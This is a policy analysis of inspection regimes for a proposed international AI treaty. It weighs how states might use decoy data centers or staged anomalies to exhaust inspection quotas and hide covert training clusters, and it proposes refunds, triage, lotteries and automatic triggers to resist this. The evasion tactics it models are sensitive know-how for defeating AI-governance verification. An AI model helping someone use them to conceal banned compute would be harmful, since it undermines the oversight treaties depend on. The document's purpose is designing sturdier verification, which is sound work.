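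Big powers fall into three types. Doves would lose by attacking even an unarmed state, hawks would gain by attacking even an armed one, and opportunists would attack only if the state were unarmed. Suppose that weapons make an attack ten points less attractive, after accounting for the danger of leaving them in place. If the big power cannot inspect and thinks there is a 30% chance of weapons, the expected value of attacking is three points lower than if it knew the state was unarmed.

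| Big power's gain from attacking an unarmed state | Known to be unarmed | Known to be armed | Refuses inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 (dove) | no attack | no attack | no attack |
| 0 to 3 (weak opportunist) | attack | no attack | no attack |
| 3 to 10 (strong opportunist) | attack | no attack | attack |
| Above 10 (hawk) | attack | attack | attack |

Refusing inspections thus protects an unarmed state from weak opportunists, but it exposes an armed state to strong opportunists, who would have stayed away if they had been sure it had weapons. In the model, the small power may gain or lose on balance, depending on how common each kind of opponent is. If everyone expects ambiguity, an armed state that openly shows its weapons could also be attacked, because the big power could take the openness as a sign that the state is the dangerous type.

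The main result is that ambiguity can reduce the spread of weapons. If inspections reveal everything, an unarmed state faces attack from every opportunist, so it tries to arm. If nobody can see whether it is armed, it gets some protection without paying for weapons, and it arms only if the chance of an attack is high enough to justify the expense. For example, if a program costs 2 points, works half the time and produces weapons worth 10 points in a war, arming is worthwhile only when the chance of an attack exceeds 40%.

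Doves and hawks never lose from this ambiguity, because an inspection would not change what they do. Opportunists gain only if weapons are expensive enough for ambiguity to make arming much less likely. If weapons are cheap, the small power will probably build them anyway, and some opportunists would rather know whether it has. If weapons are so expensive that the small power would not arm even in full view, the usual case for inspections holds.

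Baliga and Sjöström also let the big power send a message first. In one outcome, many opportunists demand inspections, which leads the small power to arm, while doves and hawks both send a conciliatory message. The small power has to believe the conciliatory message often enough not to arm. With the numbers above, hawks must therefore make up less than 40% of hawks and doves combined.

### Why hidden chips deter less than hidden weapons

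Deterrence by doubt requires that fighting an armed state be worse for the attacker than tolerating it. A state can use a chemical warhead against an invader the same day. A data center adds almost nothing to the harm an attacker would suffer until it has produced an AI system with military value, yet leaving it alone may be very dangerous. When the condition for deterrence isn't met, doubt makes an attack more attractive.

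Suppose the accuser rates the harm to itself from an air strike, in money and diplomatic trouble, at 2 points, and the harm from a hidden cluster left running at 10. Under the model, the accuser would strike any building it thought had more than a 20% chance of holding the cluster. One elaborate decoy could easily exceed that threshold. If forty buildings looked equally suspicious and only one held the cluster, each would have a 2.5% chance, and none would be worth bombing. Many decoys may therefore protect a site from strikes as well as from inspections. They would not protect the country from sanctions, because those do not depend on knowing which building holds the cluster.

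The model also differs from a decoy campaign in that the small power creates doubt by refusing inspections, which a state must accept if it wants to exhaust an inspection quota.

### Did Saddam Hussein want to be doubted?

A state has a harder problem if one enemy would attack it for being weak and another would attack first to stop it from becoming strong. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models this case and finds that whether ambiguity makes sense depends on how hawkish the two enemies are and how accurate their intelligence is. Iraq before 2003 was in roughly this position, with Iran as the first enemy and the United States as the second.

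The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam had bluffed. Its analysts wrote in *Regime Strategic Intent* that he wanted sanctions lifted but feared that inspections would expose Iraq's weakness to Iran. He compared an inspection to a blow on a warrior's wrist, which can disable the whole arm. The analysts thought he never resolved the contradiction between disarming to end sanctions and appearing armed to deter his neighbors.

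Saddam said something similar after his capture. The FBI held twenty formal interviews and at least five conversations with him in 2004, according to the National Security Archive's *Saddam Hussein Talks to the FBI* (2009). According to Reuters' *FBI says Saddam's weapons bluff aimed at Iran*, notes from that June record that he worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's vulnerabilities than about how the United States would respond if he kept inspectors out.

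The *Iraqi Perspectives Project* (2006), an American military study, describes a meeting at which Saddam told senior colleagues that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. When someone suggested removing all doubt about it, he refused because he thought such a declaration might encourage Israel to attack. RFE/RL reported that even many senior Iraqi officers were unsure until late 2002 whether Iraq had such weapons.

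This evidence is weaker than it looks. The story of the meeting comes from Ali Hassan al-Majid, known as Chemical Ali, who also told the Survey Group that Saddam liked to say the "better part of war was deceiving." The Survey Group complained that he talked at length without giving substantial information. Other witnesses were prisoners facing trial, who had reason to please their questioners or shift blame. The Emptywheel blog post *The Iraq Survey Group Leads Its Witness Saddam Hussein* (2009) argues that Saddam's questioner steered him into saying he would rearm against Iran.

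The Survey Group's own findings also weaken the case that Saddam was bluffing. Al-Majid and a former minister both said that Saddam never openly discussed deception or bluffing as a policy. Between 1998 and 2003, Iraqi leaders saw Iran as a long-term danger but a low immediate risk. They expected to see an invasion force assembling before any attack, and some thought other countries would step in. Years of sanctions were a lot to accept for a bluff meant to protect against an attack they did not expect soon.

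Helfont notes that Iraq also insisted in public that it had no banned weapons and challenged inspectors to prove otherwise. In private, at a June 1995 party meeting, Saddam said that Iraq possessed no biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, according to a summary in the Wilson Center's *Saddam Hussein Meeting with Ba’ath Party Members*. He later told the FBI that destroying weapons without UN supervision had been a mistake, which suggests that he did not want doubt about Iraq's weapons to last.

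Much of the obstruction has simpler explanations. Saddam had good reason to fear assassination, and UNSCOM wanted to enter his guards' buildings. According to Braut-Hegghammer, Iraqi officials also kept acting as if they had something to hide even after Saddam ordered full cooperation in August 1995, because leaders had weak control over their subordinates. Saddam probably welcomed Iran's doubts, but there is much less evidence that he obstructed inspectors to create them.

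### A suspicion he could not switch off

It is hard to show that the doubts protected Iraq. Iran did not invade, but Iraq's leaders had thought an invasion unlikely anyway. In April 2001 Iran fired more than 60 missiles at an Iranian opposition group's base in Iraq, so if Iran feared hidden weapons, that fear did not prevent a limited attack.

Saddam misread the United States, the opponent that mattered. According to the Survey Group, by late 2002 he had persuaded himself that it would not invade and that any attack would resemble the four days of bombing in December 1998. His attempt to clear up the doubts about his weapons failed. The Middle East Forum's *About Those Iraqi WMD* recounts that he decided to cooperate with the UN so as "not to give President Bush any excuses to start a war." His government ordered officials to remove all traces of old weapons programs, but American intelligence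 intercepted the orders and took them for another deception.

Iraq's disclosures in 1995 made inspectors and American leaders more certain that it was hiding something else, according to War on the Rocks' *The Icarus Trap*. A state that had staged suspicious activity at forty sites would face the same problem if it received an ultimatum. It could announce that the sites were fakes and open them all, but its accusers might conclude that it had just moved the chips elsewhere.

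However, suspicion may not have caused the war. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides scholars into two schools. One holds that the Bush administration mainly feared Iraq's weapons and links to terrorists, and the other that it wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. If the second school is right, removing the doubts might not have saved Saddam, though by leaving them in place he would still have given his enemies a public justification for war.

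### What suspicion could trigger under the MIRI draft

The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues provides for responses harsher than an inspection, and the harshest is in one respect the easiest to start.

| Response | What it requires | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspection | credible information about dangerous AI activities | Executive Council, by consensus |
| Extra monitoring, surrender of chips or a call for sanctions | a finding that a party violated the treaty | Executive Council |
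| Sabotage, seizure of chips or a military strike | credible evidence of banned work toward superintelligence | any party, with Council review afterward |

The last row summarizes Article XII, which calls such measures Protective Actions. Except in an emergency, a state must first try other approaches, such as trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must also publish its reasons, name its targets and say what would make it stop. Other parties promise not to retaliate against a measured action. Nobody has to approve an attack beforehand, whereas the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory.

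This makes exhausting the inspections dangerous for the state that does it. Once the twenty visits are used up, an accuser that is still worried may have no way to look inside a building, but it can still attack it with a cyberweapon or a missile.

Scher and colleagues cite precedents for such attacks. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm to destroy Iranian centrifuges in 2010. In June 2025 Israel bombed many of Iran's nuclear facilities, and American aircraft joined nine days later. These attacks all hit real facilities, so they don't show what a government would do about a building it thought might be a decoy.

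Because the draft ties Protective Actions to work aimed at superintelligence, a dummy campus that looked able to hold 100,000 chips would be the decoy most likely to be bombed. A small room with sixteen chips would be less likely to provoke a strike, so the cheapest decoys are also the safest for the state that builds them.

Similar dangers exist without a treaty. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a form of deterrence they called mutual assured AI malfunction. If one state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert methods and escalating to attacks on data centers if necessary. Such a policy depends on what rivals believe is happening inside a building, and a state that stages activity there deliberately misleads them.

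### Leaks

A decoy also needs people who know what it is. If each of them had a 1% chance per year of revealing the secret, the chance of at least one leak within a year would be 18% with twenty people and 98% with forty decoys that had ten insiders each.

The draft treaty would probably make leaks more common. It protects employees, contractors and suppliers who report violations in good faith, and those violations include "evasion of verification," which seems broad enough to cover a decoy campaign. Other parties to the treaty would offer informants and their families asylum. Punishing an informant would also be a violation, so a state that arrested someone for reporting a decoy facility could commit a clear breach even if it was unclear whether the decoy itself was one.

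A careful state would hide from most of its workforce which sites were decoys, much as Soviet officers told troops bound for Cuba to expect a cold climate. Builders could put up a dummy data center believing it was real. But a handful of planners would still know every fake site, and one who defected could give inspectors the whole list. Any suspicious building missing from the list would then stand out, so the defector could help inspectors find the real site even without knowing where it was.

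### Denial and power

Staging suspicious activity is less risky if nobody can prove it was staged. A government can decline to explain a stalled commercial project, but forged shipping records or a scripted phone call are harder to explain away.

But deniable activity tends to be less alarming, because it has a plausible innocent explanation. Analysts have seen many stalled projects, and one more may not persuade the Executive Council to use one of its visits. If a state forges evidence to make the building more convincing, investigators could expose the forgery. Deniable activity can still alarm an accuser who is already inclined to believe the worst, as some American analysts were about the tunnels at Kumchang-ri.

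A powerful state may also feel safe even if others catch it. The United States and China could each veto a Council finding against itself, and attacking either one would risk nuclear war. In the terms of Baliga and Sjöström's model, nearly every opponent of such a country is a dove, because an attack would badly hurt the attacker whether or not the country has hidden chips.

Yet rivals could respond without attacking. A major power that cheats on an AI treaty presumably hopes to get ahead while others hold back. If its decoys convince rivals that it has forty secret clusters, they may secretly resume their own training runs or leave the treaty. The cheater would then have given up its head start to protect one site. For the United States or China, this is probably a more serious risk than sanctions or bombing, and it grows as the decoys become more convincing.

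### A state with nothing to hide

So far we have considered a state that is protecting a real violation. Another state might have no hidden chips and stage activity only to make the treaty look useless or its accusers look foolish. Extra surveillance would not worry it much, because there would be nothing to find.

The draft treaty gives a state that wants out a reason to stage suspicious activity rather than withdraw openly. Withdrawal requires twelve months' notice, during which the state must give up its covered chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently inoperable. It also remains subject to Protective Actions after it leaves. If other members lost faith in the treaty and abandoned it first, the state could keep its chips.

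A cheater wants suspicions to linger, but this state needs a prompt inspection and a public result. Even a strike could serve its purpose, because if an accuser bombed an empty building, the Council could find that the attack had been unnecessary and act against the attacker. That would harm the accuser's reputation far more than a wasted visit would. But the state would be risking its own people's lives, and it could not be sure that the attacker would stop at one building.

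An inspection that finds an empty site embarrasses the accuser. A host that staged the evidence to discredit inspections has to fear proof that it did so, which would embarrass the host instead. A state hiding a real violation would mind exposure less if the real site was still hidden, although it would then face closer scrutiny.

A cheater caught building decoys would be safer if other states built them too, because governments could not be sure that a decoy was a sign of cheating. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that a country is cheating, that half of all cheaters would build decoys, and that only 5% of other states would. Finding a decoy then raises the chance of cheating to 53%. If 25% of non-cheaters would also build decoys, to embarrass rivals or to draw missiles away from military sites, the chance rises only to 18%.

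The host's behavior gives some further evidence. A government that opens the building within hours and invites journalists probably has no chips there and wants everyone to know it. One that argues over access for days may be hiding chips, protecting ordinary military secrets, or stalling to waste analysts' time. A cheater could open its decoys just as quickly as an innocent government would, but then analysts could soon dismiss each one and move on to the next building.

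## Quota and cost rules that would resist deliberate exhaustion

Without an inspection quota, decoys would have nothing to exhaust, but few governments would accept unlimited visits to their data centers. A treaty with a quota therefore needs other rules to stop decoys from using it up. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found challenge inspections in six of them, but they left questions of law and sovereignty aside. MIRI's draft allows twenty inspections a year in each country. It has no rule for wasted visits, no charges for either side and no limit on the length of a visit.

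### Why the inspected party wants a limit

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call the tradeoff between transparency and security the central political challenge for some AI agreements. A state must reveal enough to show that it complies, but it may believe that revealing so much makes it less safe. They assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI, so the data hall that inspectors want to enter may hold military secrets. In November 1961 the Soviet Union withdrew its offer of on-site inspections and said the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies," according to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*. Later reports of American eavesdropping through UNSCOM show that such fears are not always an excuse.

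An accuser could also use inspections to harass a rival's industry. If ten visits a year each slowed a 100 MW campus by 10% for two days, they would cost its owner about $4.7 million. The owner would probably worry more about what the inspectors saw, such as the design of its computing clusters.

A fixed limit on inspections protects the inspected country from endless requests. Even an innocent country can't end the suspicion, because it can't prove that it has no hidden data center anywhere. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, warns against designing verification around worst-case fears. In AI, one such fear is that a rival will secretly build superintelligence first, and a government that takes it seriously will always have a reason to ask for another visit.

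States would accept a higher limit on inspections more easily if each visit were narrower. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests protecting trade secrets by checking only randomly chosen chips or racks. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows more automated monitoring and less physical access at sensitive declared facilities. At a suspected site, inspectors mainly need to learn whether AI chips are present, which they can do without reading any data.

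### Cheap checks before a full inspection

Under the draft's dispute procedure, a state can ask about a suspicious building and should receive an explanation within five days. A treaty could make this step routine and add a cheap visit that would not count toward the quota, in which two technicians spend an hour walking through the building and counting any AI servers. They would recognize an empty shell as easily as a full inspection team would.

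American scientists expected a similar benefit from cheap checks during the test-ban talks. *Memorandum for the Record by Keeny*, written in January 1960, says that additional seismic data would probably cut the number of suspicious events by at least half. Keeny also thought that Moscow's uncertainty about how much the United States learned from secret intelligence would itself deter cheating.

The main drawback is that asking a question first warns the accused state. A thousand chips fit in 125 standard servers, which a few trucks could remove in five days. The draft lets other parties watch a site and search departing vehicles during the 24 hours after the Council calls for an inspection. That right should begin when the accusing state asks its question, and that state should be able to skip the question if nobody can watch the exits.

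An accuser could abuse the procedure by asking hundreds of questions about military construction. A standard form would limit the damage. It could cover only the building's owner, its power use and the number of AI chips inside, and the treaty could cap how many forms a state may send each year.

### Refunds and charges

A treaty could return a wasted inspection to the quota if the inspected party created the suspicion that led to it. The American offer of seven test-ban inspections included a narrow version of this rule. If the host closed off a military installation, the requesting party could cancel the visit without having it count against the quota.

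Refunds would be rare if they required proof that the host had staged the evidence, because a decoy can look just like a stalled commercial project. A more practical test is whether the host explained the building when asked. If it gave no explanation that others could check, and inspectors then found nothing, the visit would not count against the quota. An honest host could avoid this by answering the question or, if the building's purpose was secret, by letting in the two technicians.

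Refunds reduce the penalty for careless accusations. An accuser could ignore a reasonable explanation, find an empty hall and demand its inspection back. An independent panel should therefore decide whether to grant refunds, and the treaty should cap visits at perhaps forty a year, including refunds. The draft's Executive Council would be a poor choice for this role because the United States or China could veto a refund for an inspection of its own facilities.

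A treaty could also charge the host for visits to look-alikes it had failed to explain. The bill would hardly matter for large decoys, since even a $450,000 inspection would add little to the cost of a $140 million shell. It would matter more for small ones, since a $110,000 bill would make a $30,000 dummy computer room almost five times as expensive. A false tip about an ordinary basement would bring no charge, because the host would have nothing there to explain. Honest states with stalled projects might have to pay, and an accuser could run up their bills by choosing those projects for inspection.

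Allowing more inspections as the number of suspicious sites grows would work better against large decoys than a financial charge. President Eisenhower's advisers considered such a rule. A draft instruction in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Tabs A and B to Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals* (1960) set the number of inspections at 20% of unidentified seismic events above a certain magnitude. In an AI treaty, the same percentage would allow twenty visits for a hundred suspicious sites.

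Suppose inspectors choose sites at random and have a 90% chance of recognizing the real one if they visit it. If a state adds 100 decoys to a list of 100 sites, a fixed quota of 20 visits gives inspectors a 9% chance of finding the real site, down from 18%. A quota of 20% of the sites would rise to 40 visits, keeping the chance at 18%. The percentage quota would also give the host a reason to explain its innocent buildings, because each one removed from the list would reduce the number of visits. In a paper attached to Keeny's memorandum, George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, made a similar argument about encouraging the Soviet Union to improve the monitoring system.

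An accuser could abuse a percentage quota by calling more buildings suspicious. The 1960 instruction had an alternative quota of 10% of all the events the system located, in case the two sides could not agree on which events were unidentified. An AI treaty could count every building with a power connection above 1 MW and allow inspections of 2% of them. A country with a thousand such buildings would have to accept twenty visits. Accusers couldn't inflate this count, but it would give little protection against decoys, because a hundred decoys would add only two visits. A reasonable compromise would be a fixed quota of twenty visits plus one for every five buildings that the host had failed to explain.

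Kistiakowsky's numbers apply only partly to an AI treaty. Keeny argued that inspectors did not need to check every suspicious event, because a state would need a series of secret tests to create a real threat. A single training run might be enough to do serious harm, so AI inspectors may need to inspect a larger share of suspicious sites.

### Sealed evidence and paid inspections

Decoys discredit an accuser only if other governments judge an inspection request by what inspectors found. A treaty could require reviewers to consider instead whether the evidence the accuser had on the day of the request would have persuaded a careful analyst. This would protect an accuser fooled by a good decoy. Existing abuse clauses do not clearly provide that protection.

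The accuser would have to prove what it knew at the time without warning the suspect. Under the draft, the treaty's technical body passes everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China, so evidence against either country would reach that country's government. The accuser could instead deposit a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the evidence file. The code does not reveal the file's contents, but reviewers who received the file after the inspection could use the code to check that nobody had changed it.

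The rules should require an accuser to include any dissenting assessments by its own agencies, since it might otherwise leave contrary evidence out of the file. The American case against Kumchang-ri, for example, would have looked much weaker with the CIA's doubts attached. Reviewers should also expect stronger evidence from an accuser whose earlier requests have led to decoys.

Another rule would let accusers buy extra inspections after the quota ran out, since a visit can be worth far more than it costs. A cheating state could then no longer block further inspections by using up twenty visits. It would have to exhaust the accuser's money. That would be very hard with shells that each cost hundreds of times as much as an inspection, but still possible with false tips.

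At a flat price, a rich government could buy enough visits to harass a rival. If the price started at $250,000 and doubled with each extra visit, the first three would cost $1.75 million in total, but the tenth alone would cost $128 million. Poorer governments could afford only one or two, so the treaty should refund the payment when inspectors find a violation. The host should receive compensation only for disruption. Otherwise a state might stage suspicious activity to earn money, much as North Korea obtained food for opening its empty tunnels.

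A treaty body would need trained teams in reserve before it could sell extra visits, because money would not produce inspectors immediately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as feasible today but labor-intensive and hard to scale.

### Random visits and construction notices

A treaty could also require a monthly public lottery to choose one suspicious site for a visit that doesn't count against the quota. Nobody would have to accuse the host, and the visits would continue after accusers had used their twenty inspections. This fits von Stengel's finding that, if the inspector commits to announced odds, the state complies as long as inspections remain.

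With a hundred sites on the list, a monthly draw gives each about an 11% chance of at least one visit a year. Adding twenty ordinary inspections at randomly chosen sites would raise that to 29%. In the earlier example, where the penalty was four times the gain from cheating, the real site had to face at least a 22% chance of a visit to deter a violation. The lottery alone would not reach that level, but it would help in combination with the quota.

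A lottery also leaves useful information unused. Keeny wrote that the first American test-ban proposals used random selection because Washington thought the Soviet Union would never let the other side choose what to inspect. When Soviet negotiators themselves proposed letting the other side choose, he favored it because the United States could then use its secret intelligence. For the same reason, random visits should supplement inspections that accusers choose, not replace them. Accusers might also try to fill the lottery list with a rival's military sites, so both sides would need to agree on measurable criteria for listing a site, such as power use and cooling capacity.

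Advance notice of construction would deal with decoys earlier. The draft requires 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, but no notice of new buildings. A treaty could require states to report the owner, purpose and schedule of every project with a power connection above 1 MW before work begins. An unreported dummy data center would then be a violation whatever it contained, and accusers would no longer have to show what it was meant to conceal. A state that did report the dummy would have to put a false explanation in writing, which investigators could check against permits and suppliers' records.

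Baker and colleagues suggest checking that AI data centers have no hidden rooms where a state could put undeclared chips. Inspectors could do this during construction, before a building contains any secrets, if states gave notice of their projects. But these notices would not expose a dummy room in an existing office, and an accuser could treat every late project as a false declaration. States should be able to update their construction schedules without a penalty, because honest projects are often delayed.

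### Twenty inspections and a hundred suspicious sites

To compare refunds with triage, suppose a country has 100 suspicious sites, of which one is a hidden data center, 39 are innocent buildings and 60 are decoys. Inspectors visit one site at a time, chosen at random, and have a 90% chance of recognizing the data center when they visit it.

With refunds, a visit does not count toward the quota if investigators can show that the host created the suspicion, which they can do for half of the decoys. With triage, analysts spend the first four weeks on cheap checks. These checks rule out 31 innocent buildings and 30 decoys, but they also have a 10% chance of wrongly ruling out the real site.

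| Rule | Average visits allowed | Chance of finding the site in a year, one week per visit | Chance of finding the site in a year, two weeks per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain quota | 20 | 18% | 18% |
| Quota with refunds | 28 | 26% | 23% |
| Quota with triage | 20 | 42% | 42% |
| Quota with both | 32 | 68% | 50% |

Refunds have the same effect as removing the 30 provable decoys from the count. That leaves 70 sites for 20 quota places, so the chance of detection is 0.9 × 20/70, or 26%. Triage reduces the list to 39 sites if the real one is still on it, which raises the chance of detection to 0.9 × 0.9 × 20/39, or 42%.

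Refunds do not recover the time spent on a decoy. If each inspection takes two weeks from request to result, inspectors can make only 26 visits in a year, and the chance with refunds alone falls to 23%. It would still be 23% if investigators could prove that all sixty decoys were staged, because the year would end before inspectors used up their quota.

Refunds also produce late discoveries. With one-week visits and a plain quota, inspectors who find the real site take an average of ten and a half weeks, long enough for a cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents to complete six banned training runs. With refunds, the average is about fifteen weeks, because the extra visits come last. Several teams working at once could remove much of this delay. Five teams could make 28 one-week visits in about six weeks if the Council approved requests in batches.

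The advantage of triage depends on whether cheap checks can expose decoys. If they ruled out the 31 innocent buildings but none of the decoys, the chance of detection would be 23%, slightly lower than with refunds. Satellite images alone might produce that result. Walk-throughs should do much better, because a decoy builder can imitate cooling equipment far more cheaply than a hall full of chips.

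### How a veto makes the quota irrelevant

Under MIRI's draft, quota and cost rules would hardly affect the United States or China, since each could veto any inspection on its own territory. If the Council approved only five requests a year, inspectors facing a hundred suspicious sites with no triage would have a 4.5% chance of finding the real one, whether the quota was twenty or two hundred.

Inspections face obstacles besides the veto, because the inspected party must approve the inspectors and the Council can raise the quota only by consensus. A government with this much control could keep inspectors out without decoys, though it might still use decoys to avoid the suspicion that a veto would cause.

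*Article X*, an undated version of the same rules on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about superintelligence, requires only a majority of the Council, so no single government on a large Council could block an inspection. If the Council had only two members, either could still block one, because a majority would require both.

The quota could matter more for other countries, which have no veto. But the United States and China would both have to approve each visit, so either could shield a country it protects from inspection.

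New START shows that a quota can matter little if a state is determined to refuse inspections. The treaty allowed up to 18 a year, but in August 2022 Russia exempted all its sites from inspection. According to DFNC's *Temporary Measures*, it cited a clause allowing temporary exemptions "in exceptional cases." JURIST's *Russia halts nuclear arms inspections under New START treaty with US* (2022) reports that Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov blamed an American notice of a planned inspection, which he called an "outright provocation." He also complained that Western sanctions made it unreasonably difficult for Russia to inspect American sites. Panda likewise considers politics, more than technology, the main obstacle to nuclear verification.

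The obvious remedy is to take away the suspected state's vote on its own case, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. But on a Council of two, the other member would then decide alone and could approve every request it made, so the inspected state would need a firm quota for protection. A quota makes the most sense as part of a bargain in which a government gives up its right to refuse individual visits in return for a limit on their number.

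Another solution would be to give the decision to the Director-General, who heads the treaty's technical body. The draft already lets the Director-General change some technical thresholds immediately in an emergency, for thirty days, without the Council's approval. With a similar power over inspections, the Director-General could send a team before the Council had finished debating. This would work only if the treaty also suspended each Council member's veto over the technical body's decisions.

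### Automatic triggers

In a proposal published by Uppsala University after a research event in April 2026, Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggested inspections that no government would have to request. They argue that verification should not depend on a government's willingness to accuse, because states have historically not requested challenge inspections when the violator has a powerful protector. Instead, an international network would collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, along with data volunteered by companies, and an anomaly in computing activity would automatically trigger an inspection.

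An empty site would then not discredit any accuser, and a powerful protector would have no accuser to pressure. Past treaties offer some support for using an international body. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues found that international institutions carried out nine of the 13 challenge mechanisms in a database of arms control agreements, but only 21% of all mechanisms. Negotiators may therefore prefer neutral inspectors for confrontational visits. But 13 cases are very few, and the database records what treaties provided for, not how well it worked.

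Automatic triggers would also make some decoys cheaper. If a high, steady electricity load could trigger an inspection, a state could cause one by running heaters or old servers in an existing factory. Drawing 10 MW for two weeks uses 3,360 megawatt-hours, which would cost about $270,000 at an assumed price of $80 per megawatt-hour. That is close to the price of one inspection and far below the $140 million for a new shell. The real site could generate its own power and volunteer no data, so it might never trigger an inspection.

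An accuser could manipulate the system too. American companies run much of the world's cloud computing, so other governments might suspect them of supplying misleading data about a rival. The network would need to check important data against a source the accuser does not control.

False alarms would be a problem even if nobody cheated. With the error rates from the earlier example of a thousand large buildings, the system would trigger about fifty visits to innocent sites, well over twice the draft's quota. Requiring a suspicious chip shipment as well would leave only about one false alarm, and a state would have to fake both signals to add another. But requiring both signals would catch only 45% of real sites.

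Keeping the trigger formula secret would make the trigger harder to set off on purpose, but the inspected party could not check that the formula was fair. The treaty body could deposit a hash of the formula in January and publish the formula in December. It could also visit only a random share of the sites that set off the trigger, so a state could not count on each staged anomaly using up an inspection.

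Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave the calibration of the triggers to later work, although it would largely determine whether their system could resist staged alarms. It would be safer if a trigger led first to a question for the host instead of an inspection. The host would have five days to explain the anomaly or admit two technicians, while observers watched the exits. Only unexplained cases would lead to a full inspection. A staged anomaly would then usually waste an hour-long visit, and accusers would keep their twenty inspections for other sites.
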